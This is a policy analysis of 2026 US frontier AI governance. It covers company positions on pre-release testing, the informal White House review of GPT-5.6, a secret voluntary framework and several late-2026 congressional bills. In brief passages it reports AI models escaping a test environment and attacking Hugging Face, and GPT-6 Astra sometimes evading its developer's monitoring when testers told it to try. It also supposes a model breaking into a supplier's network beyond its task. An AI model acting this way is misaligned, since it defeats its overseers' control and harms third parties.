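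Membership would initially cover developers that had trained a model at 10^26 FLOP, until experts could replace that threshold with a test of dangerous abilities. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risks. Google doesn't specify what would happen if the FARO doubted the attestation.

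That omission makes it unclear who would decide whether to release a model. If the developer only has to file a statement, the developer still decides. But Google also writes that the FARO could "standardize and verify" safety practices before launch, and it hopes other countries will automatically accept models that the FARO has verified. If a developer had to wait for that verification, the system would resemble approval by a private body. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) takes the first view, describing the plan as self-certification rather than a discretionary government power to block.

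Google's audits would initially be much weaker than Anthropic's evaluations. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether a company had followed its own procedures. The company could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's global affairs president, Kent Walker (2026), called the audits voluntary. Developers might have to submit the models themselves to independent audits, but only once agreed standards existed. The plan's benchmarks would cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control.

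The company did accept government testing alongside the FARO. Google DeepMind had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. The June paper also supported giving the government early access to models with sensitive national security abilities, as described in the executive order.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, promoted a FINRA-style standards body in July, and by mid-August the White House was considering one that would examine and test models before deployment, according to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构* in the Chinese financial publication Wallstreetcn. Sacks preferred voluntary ratings like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was therefore choosing between two forms of self-regulation.

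### Microsoft: assessment before release, under clear rules

In his July interview with Nolan, Smith said frontier models need to be assessed before release. He described the government's approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and thought officials had used export controls against Fable because they had no better tool. He wanted the government to have enough power to act when necessary without being heavy-handed.

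Smith supported testing and probably some power to stop a release, since he defended the decision to stop one. He didn't say whether a developer should need permission for every release. Microsoft took a much firmer position in 2023, when it proposed that a new regulator license both powerful models, before their deployment, and the data centres that train them. Pielemeier and colleagues still treat the 2023 document as the main statement of Microsoft's policy, but Smith didn't renew the call for licences in July.

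Later that month, Microsoft and Meta joined Nvidia and other technology companies in urging policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on models with downloadable weights (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). That position does not necessarily conflict with a power to block a particular dangerous model. By mid-September, Microsoft was also publicly warning about AI safety alongside OpenAI and Anthropic (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*).

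The three companies had already agreed on one measure. In June, Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed a letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders. The aim was to make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Such screening would be useful whichever testing system Congress chose, because it would hinder attackers who used a model whose dangers testers had missed.

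### Meta: early access, but no delay

Meta was the clearest opponent of anything that might delay a release. In June, the administration was pressing it to submit its models for federal review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, described Meta as the only major American developer still resisting.

In August, Mark Zuckerberg proposed an alternative in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Developers would give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, along with engineers to help find and repair security flaws. Officials could then start work early, without "meaningfully delaying" the public's access to the finished model. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he believed that even a month's delay could threaten America's lead over China.

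Testing during training would help under almost any of the proposals before Congress. A tester who had studied an early version could prepare better attacks for the final one, and CAISI would be less likely to miss OpenAI's deadline. Testers would still need time with the finished model, because an unfinished one may lack abilities that appear later in training and wouldn't have the safeguards the developer planned to add.

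Zuckerberg also objected more broadly to restricting models. He argued that if everyone had AI with superhuman security skills, defenders would use it to harden every system, whereas one person with sole access could break into almost anything. This may be true in the long run, but a hospital with old software and a small technical staff can take months to install a fix, while an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw the same day. Zuckerberg himself proposed special help for critical systems in the near term.

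Zuckerberg did propose a form of approval inside Meta. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. The government would have no part in that decision.

The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump called Zuckerberg a week later, and that Zuckerberg raised objections to the FINRA-style regulator but did not ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the regulator should share Trump's light-touch approach. He apparently thought that if a regulator was coming anyway, its staff would matter as much as its legal powers.

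### xAI, and whether anyone answered OpenAI

xAI's views are harder to establish. It had agreed to CAISI testing in May, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, then lobbied against the voluntary review in Trump's draft order. Pielemeier and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of the five most vocal developers. In August, Sacks said on his podcast that Musk supported the idea of film-style ratings. Musk didn't respond to a request for comment on the White House's plans, so the claim rests on the word of someone who was promoting the idea himself.

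It isn't clear that any of the four companies replied directly to OpenAI's request for mandatory testing without pre-release approval. Google's chapter on frontier regulation doesn't mention OpenAI's blueprint, and Smith didn't comment on it in his July interview. Amodei didn't name OpenAI in his essay, but he was pleased that Anthropic's "peers" were coming round to positions it had held for years.

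## The release of GPT-5.6: a voluntary review in practice

Congress had passed none of these proposals when OpenAI finished its next model, GPT-5.6, so the White House and the company settled the release between themselves. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 customers after sending their names to the government. It released the model to the public on July 9, less than six weeks after Trump issued his order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

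### Who asked, and what they asked for

OpenAI gave its public account in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most capable of the three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, and "at their request" was starting with a few trusted partners. It said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed because it saw a limited preview as the best path to a wider release within weeks.

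OpenAI executives told reporters that they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. They said they couldn't share how the White House decided, and OpenAI didn't name the customers.

Most of what is known about the government's side comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. One source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* gives a harsher account, saying Lutnick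 warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval.

Accounts also differ on how much say officials had over which customers got access. In a staff memo obtained by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Nobody has said whether officials rejected any customers, or whether OpenAI would have served a customer they objected to.

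The White House has not publicly cited legal authority for the request and says it needed none because OpenAI was free to refuse. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold found that AI companies were confused about who was in charge, because this request came from the White House and the export controls on Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department.

### How long the delay lasted

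CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. The June executive order gave CAISI no role, as Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out, but it was the office with a testing agreement and staff who knew how to test models.

Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions that Thursday. The source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", and *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) attributed the same claim to OpenAI itself. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI could have waited for approval that it didn't legally need.

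The public got the model thirteen days after the first customers did. Some of that delay might have happened anyway. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts. OpenAI's announcement also gave its uncertainty about the model's hacking abilities as a reason for a phased release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't expected a limit of around 20 partners or government approval of each one. The request may therefore have affected who could use GPT-5.6 during those two weeks more than it affected the date of the public release.

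### A model below its developer's own danger line

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as much output. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks reliably, and rated it below "critical", the highest level on the company's scale.

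The government's classified threshold wasn't due until August. If officials were measuring new models against Mythos in the meantime, it was a poor long-term standard, because every leading developer's next model would soon match it.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI could legally have released the model to everyone on June 26. But two weeks earlier, it had seen its main rival lose two products to export controls, reportedly after the rival refused an official request.

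The government was also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contract work to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Piracy Monitor, *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks*). After Anthropic objected to some military uses of its models, the Pentagon blacklisted it and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Any AI company could see that a dispute with the administration might lose it federal business. But no report connects OpenAI's contracts with its decision on GPT-5.6, so the export controls are better evidence of pressure.

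Other companies did refuse, at least for a while. When Meta resisted federal review in June, the White House publicly urged it to agree, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), but imposed no known penalty. Meta may not have had a model that worried officials as much. In September, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported. Britain has much less power over an American developer than Washington does, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

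The review was legally voluntary, but a sensible executive would have hesitated to refuse it. The evidence that officials explicitly threatened OpenAI is thin, because it rests on a second-hand account of one phone call. They would not have needed to make a threat if OpenAI already knew what had happened to Anthropic.

### What approval without a statute leaves out

Critics said the arrangement amounted to licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were choosing who got the model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

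| | GPT-5.6 | A new drug under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None published | The law lists the grounds for refusal |
| Deadline | None announced | 180 days, unless the company agrees to more |
| Reasons | None required | Officials must tell the company the grounds for refusal |
| Appeal | None | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Release without approval | Legal | Illegal |

The informal system clearly offers less protection on criteria, reasons and appeal. OpenAI would have had trouble finding a government decision to challenge in court, because on paper it had made the decision itself. Anthropic at least received a formal directive under a named law, although courts give companies little room to contest export controls. Customers left off OpenAI's list were in an even worse position and might not have known that officials had considered them.

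OpenAI got its answer in less than two weeks, while drug companies often wait ten months or more, even though the law sets a deadline. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no deadline. As the last row of the table shows, OpenAI also kept a legal right to release its model, a right that drug companies don't have for their drugs. The value of that right depends on whether a company can use it without being punished in some other way.

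An unpredictable process can do harm even when it is quick. Neil Chilson expected companies to "slow-walk new models" if officials could intervene without explaining why. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, said clear rules could cause a problem too, because developers might train their models to do well on a known benchmark. The government could avoid most of this problem by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret.

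Some critics objected more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Speaking about the Fable case, Brad Carson told CNN that the government may properly recall dangerous AI models if it acts with transparency and "basic fairness".

### The case that the review worked

The release also followed the sequence in Trump's order, from the government to trusted partners to the public. OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the partners received it. According to Axios's source, the previews began before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation.

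On July 9, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported that the company made significant changes at the government's request. If those changes made the model safer, the review found problems and recommended fixes, as OpenAI wants CAISI to do. Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

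This reading is plausible, and better supported than the claim that the government forced OpenAI to comply. But Altman didn't say what had changed, and he had good reason to be polite about officials who would soon review his next model. Outsiders can check only one of his three conditions, speed. They can't tell whether the government treated OpenAI fairly, or whether the flaw fixed during two weeks of testing was serious or trivial.

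### The framework of August 2026

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites Politico.

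On August 4, officials presented the final framework to companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it. Sources told Axios that some of the developers expected to follow it were therefore working from memory. The White House didn't publish the framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended briefings.

The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition, according to Axios. In September, a source summarised the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

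The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The term "national security risks" could also cover help with biological weapons, but no public account says the framework tests for that.

The National Security Agency's director decides which models the framework covers, as the order required, and officials from several offices carry out the reviews. In mid-August the White House was still deciding what roles NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have. Companies told Axios in September that they still didn't know who would review their models.

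Developers can submit a nearly finished model for a review of up to 30 days. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff, in which case the review would also restrict a company's internal use of its model.

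Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, so Meta had apparently dropped its resistance since June. The White House has not published a list of participants.

The hypothetical company's model gives serious help with hacking, so the framework would probably cover it if the company kept the weights private, but apparently not if the company planned to publish them. This is backwards for safety, because nobody can recall published weights. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary programme "was never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models. That reasonably explains why the framework leaves out Chinese developers, but not why it leaves out American ones.

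Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A White House official had told Axios that the government didn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Semafor's *Reed's view* offered a milder explanation, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because the government is still learning how to evaluate these models. The missing definitions support this view, but an unfinished standard also makes it easier for officials to treat companies differently.

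The Federation of American Scientists objected that the same officials set the standards and judge models against them, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It also found no established criteria for choosing trusted partners. The companies chosen could benefit, since they would get the strongest models before their competitors. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

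### Later releases

Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Forlini, but the framework wasn't finished then. The clearest case since then is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's measure, since it had reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it started with a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days, while keeping the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. That looks like the smoother review Altman had predicted in July, though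 OpenAI may also have learned to restrict its models before anyone asked.

The result of the government's review isn't public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, describes the company's tests and safeguards in detail but doesn't mention the government's tests. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers told it to try. Customers can't know whether government testers agreed, found something worse or didn't look.

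At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

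## The bills of late 2026 that would let the government stop a release

The September accord left every release decision with the companies that signed it. By early December, members of Congress had written bills that would give the government some of that power. The first, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model in an emergency. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would set federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed too dangerous. None had become law.

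### The AI Kill Switch Act: a shutdown order in an emergency

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled their bill on July 23, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill would let the government order a company to shut down or restrict a risky model. Companies would not need approval before releasing a model.

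The hypothetical company could therefore release its model on the day it finished testing, even though the testers had found that the model could seriously help with hacking. Homeland Security would step in only if an emergency followed. A shutdown would be quick and complete if customers used the model through the company's own servers, but it couldn't take back weights that the company had already published.

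Altman's complaint about waiting for an official does not apply to this bill, because the developer of a harmless model would never have to wait. The drawback is that the government would act late. An attacker might need only a few hours with the model to break into a power company, and before officials could act, they would have to notice the attack, trace it to the model and decide that it was an emergency.

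A shutdown also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that had built the model into its record system would lose access when the criminals did. The power to restrict a model is useful in such cases because officials could order the company to turn off the model's hacking abilities or cut off new users, and leave the rest running.

The incident that prompted the bill happened before any release, when models got out of a test environment. To deal with a similar incident, the government's power to stop a release would have to extend to models that a company is still testing or uses only internally.

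Homeland Security is a reasonable choice for a hacking emergency because it includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already helps companies respond to attacks. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would have let only the Commerce Secretary restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Passing both bills unchanged would have created a dispute over which department was in charge.

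In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. A law that used Guthrie's test would cover a model that escaped its developer's control, but it could miss the more ordinary danger of the hypothetical model that helped a criminal write an attack, because that model would be doing what its user asked.

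### What congressional leaders did in September

Congress was slow to respond to the summer's incidents. When news broke on September 4 of another OpenAI incident, which the company had known about for weeks, the Senate was still on its August recess and wouldn't return for ten days (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill would ban building such a system, but it wouldn't settle who decides whether less powerful systems can be released.

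On the day the Senate came back, Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. It was harder to find one that the Republican leaders would bring to a vote.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was reportedly working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader largely controls what the Senate votes on. Stan reported that Senate negotiators in mid-September wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. They also wanted AI companies to have a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A company that ignores this duty can be sued or fined. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

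Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, their letter asking for binding safety standards. They also asked for independent evaluations before a company deploys a model "both internally and externally", and urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The December bills included most of what they asked for.

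Very little of this legislation advanced in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking a Senate bill usually requires unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. The objections are therefore weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone, but they show that some Republicans were willing to publicly stop AI safety bills in the same month that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. As of October 9, Thune and Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal.

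House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had warned against smothering innovation, joined Trump and the AI executives outside the White House on September 29, the day they signed the accord. Voluntary commitments had an obvious appeal for Republican leaders because they took effect without a vote and the White House could point to results. In December its AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would have taken more than a year to require. Advocates answered that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that never signed, or that dislikes an auditor's conclusions, can proceed anyway.

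### Cantwell's framework

In June, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that Congress could pass anything that year. On October 7 she set out her own plan. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

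Before a set of principles could let the government stop a release, someone would have to turn it into a bill and choose between approval, mandatory standards and an emergency power. The breadth of the principles could make that harder. Marsha Blackburn's package and the first Obernolte–Trahan draft both combined frontier safety with other subjects, and both drew opponents who did not object to testing.

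The framework still matters because of Cantwell's position on the Commerce Committee. The committee has had S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, since its introduction, and would probably also oversee a new frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. A frontier bill that Cantwell opposed would struggle to get through the committee.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, argued for legislation on September 13 in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had already left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media and foreign interference online, and had failed both times. He was glad that the largest AI companies were asking for regulation, but wanted a law so that the rules would bind every developer. He thought one of the most promising suggestions was to place "truly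 independent monitors" inside the companies to evaluate risks and report them.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, went much further. It was part of a package that his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, described as "guardrails on frontier development". Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, under a system run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues called this a "full-on licensing regime". Altman's June objection fits this bill better than any other in the 2026 debate.

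Independent verification organisations would run the tests, as in the FRONTIER Act. A verifier would attack the hypothetical company's model, try to get past its filters and report that it gives serious help with hacking. The regulator would then have to decide whether the model could go on sale anyway, perhaps with stronger filters or only to a limited set of customers.

As with drug approval, this division of labour would require far fewer government testers than if CAISI examined every model itself, which weakens Lehane's argument for building capacity first. But part of the shortage would shift from government testers to licensed verifiers. The original FRONTIER Act excused developers from hiring a licensed verifier until one existed. Under an approval law, a developer without a verifier would have no evidence to submit and could not get its model approved unless Congress included an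 exception.

#### What the details would decide

The burden of approval would depend on which models need it, what standard they must meet, how long officials may take to decide and who hears appeals. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December bills gives none of these details for the MONITOR Act. Existing proposals and general administrative law suggest how much each one matters.

A lower compute threshold would quickly add to the regulator's workload. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have multiplied the number of covered models by six, according to Epoch AI's May count. The added models would mean more reports to file under a disclosure law and a longer queue under an approval law. The hypothetical company's model would need approval at either threshold.

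The standard for approval is the hardest part to write. No model could pass if developers had to prove that it would never escape human control. But if a model only had to pass tests for hacking and biological weapons capabilities, officials might have to approve one that worried them for other reasons. Congress could start with the narrower standard and let the regulator expand it to cover other dangers as the tests improved.

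If a bill sets no deadline for the government's decision, the default is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court order an agency to act when it has "unreasonably delayed". Courts usually give agencies a good deal of time, and a lawsuit can itself take months, so this would do little for a company whose model may be out of date within a year. A fixed deadline would protect developers much better, especially if a model were approved automatically when the agency missed it.

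The default on appeals is stronger, because a company can normally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court unless Congress rules it out. The judge can overturn the decision if it was unlawful or arbitrary. The hypothetical company could therefore probably sue over a refusal even if the MONITOR Act had no appeal process. But judges tend to defer to officials on technical questions, and the model would stay off the market during the case unless the court ordered otherwise.

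#### Whether the bill would formalise what Trump was already doing

Hashim and colleagues were half right that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the informal review of GPT-5.6 left OpenAI with a legal right to release the model, and the Act would remove that right.

In exchange, a developer would get a formal decision it could challenge in court. That might suit a company that expects the government to interfere anyway, but a company that expects to be left alone, as Meta largely was that summer, would lose more than it gained.

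Democrats who support the bill would also have to trust an administration they oppose, because Trump's Commerce Secretary would probably oversee the approvals until January 2029. That gives Schiff's colleagues a partisan reason to insist on published grounds and a firm deadline.

### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside the companies

Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. In an announcement of the draft carried by Targeted News Service, the sponsors called it "the boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date" on frontier AI safety requirements. Hashim and colleagues also judged it the strongest of the three frontier bills then under discussion.

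Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it, whether to customers or to its own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing models before internal use closes a gap that critics had found in S. 2938 and, less clearly, in Anthropic's framework. On-site evaluators could also see how a model behaves during ordinary work, which a tester with two weeks of access might miss. They could ask an engineer the same day why a test had failed.

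People who work inside a company can come to adopt its views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also posts inspectors at the plants it regulates, limits how long each one may stay at a site for this reason. AI evaluators would face the added temptation of a job offer from the developer. Staffing would also be a problem, because at $250,000 a person, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would cover eight evaluators at each of five developers.

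#### Is it approval under another name?

As Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a developer could release a model only if it passed a federal standard and the Secretary didn't block it, but the developer wouldn't need the government's explicit approval.

But the evaluators have to test the model before deployment, so its release would presumably wait until they had finished. Without a deadline, a slow evaluation would delay a harmless model just as a slow approval office would. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model if the deadline passed before the evaluation was finished. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act could copy that rule for most models and set a longer deadline for those that had failed an early test.

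Maloy described the aim modestly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. She also liked the clear rules, the outside check on companies' work and the room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs, who said "No industry gets to police itself," put more weight on enforcement, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

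#### Liability for what a model does

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a customer asked the hypothetical company's model to check its own network for flaws, and the model also broke into a supplier's network, the supplier could sue the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, the supplier would have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when even the developer can't fully explain why the model acted as it did. A rule without that requirement would help victims much more.

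The rule is harder to apply when a criminal tells the model to attack the supplier. The criminal intended the attack and the developer didn't, so the result depends on whose intention counts. If only the developer's intention counts, the company would be liable for nearly every misuse of its model. If the user's intention counts, the rule would cover models that do things their users didn't intend, but not the hacking danger that testers found in this one.

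Liability would affect releases even without a government order, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to fix a model before selling it. This incentive works best for damage the company can afford to pay for. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue is worth, and increasing the possible loss beyond the company's worth wouldn't make it more careful.

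#### Limits on the pace of development

The draft is the first bill in the debate to try to control how quickly models improve. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let it ban fully automated AI research.

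Inputs are easier to limit because a company can count them. If the hypothetical company could at most double its training compute each year, its next model could use up to 6×10^26 FLOP. But if its training methods became twice as efficient, that model would be as capable as one trained with the old methods on four times the original compute. A limit on inputs would have to tighten as methods improved, and officials would depend on the company to tell them by how much.

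A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but a company can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. It might spend a billion dollars before finding out that it had broken the limit. The law would need a rule for that case, such as keeping the model switched off until the following year. The wording also has companies specify the bounds, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on whether CAISI can reject bounds that are too generous.

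Opponents of delay can point to competition with China. Zuckerberg thought even a month's delay could threaten America's lead, and a yearly limit would shrink that lead by much more than a month if Chinese companies ignored it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised in September to slow down, and a company that does so alone loses ground to its American rivals as well as its Chinese ones. A law would at least keep it from losing ground to the American ones. Whether that benefit justifies the delay depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are and whether they would slow down too.

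#### Eighteen months

Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues called the draft's biggest problem. Developers would release 36 models in that time at the rate of two a month that Neil Chilson counted. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the standards would take effect in December 2028. That is after the next presidential election and a few weeks before the winner takes office, so the Trump administration would write most of the rules but leave their enforcement to a new president.

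The delay would give CAISI time to recruit the evaluators, write standards for dangers that nobody can yet measure, and find secure rooms inside the companies. If the mandate began sooner, CAISI would probably lack either the evaluators or the standards.

The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. For the first 18 months, though, there would be no embedded evaluators, so the Secretary would have to learn of a danger from voluntary testing, the companies themselves or an attack that had already happened. Jacobs's phrase "serious and immediate danger" also seems to set a higher bar than the one for blocking a release later. A finding that the hypothetical model could help criminals might not meet that bar until criminals had tried to use it.

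| Regime | Testers find serious help with hacking | Nobody has finished testing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer may release; Homeland Security can order a shutdown in an emergency | Developer may release |
| MONITOR Act | No release unless the regulator approves it anyway | No release, unless the law sets a deadline |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | Developer may release unless the Secretary issues an emergency order | Developer may release |
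| SAFE AI Act, afterwards | No release if the model fails a federal standard or the Secretary blocks it | Probably no release until testing ends |

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Johnson and Thune will then no longer decide what reaches the floor, and a Democrat will replace Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce. Cantwell is next in line to chair Senate Commerce, since the position normally goes to the new majority's senior member on the committee.

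The elections also meant that the December bills were partly preparation for the next Congress. Schiff introduced his only a month before it would lapse with the old Congress. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act hadn't formally introduced theirs. Beyer said in November that they were still asking experts for comments and working with the committees that would handle the bill. Publishing a draft in December lets them collect objections before the new committees start work.

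None of the three frontier bills would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Three months earlier, the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden those laws. But the shift is mostly among Democrats, who no longer need a Republican chair's permission to hold a vote. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three bills. Trump still wants one national standard, and he can veto a bill that lets states add their own rules.

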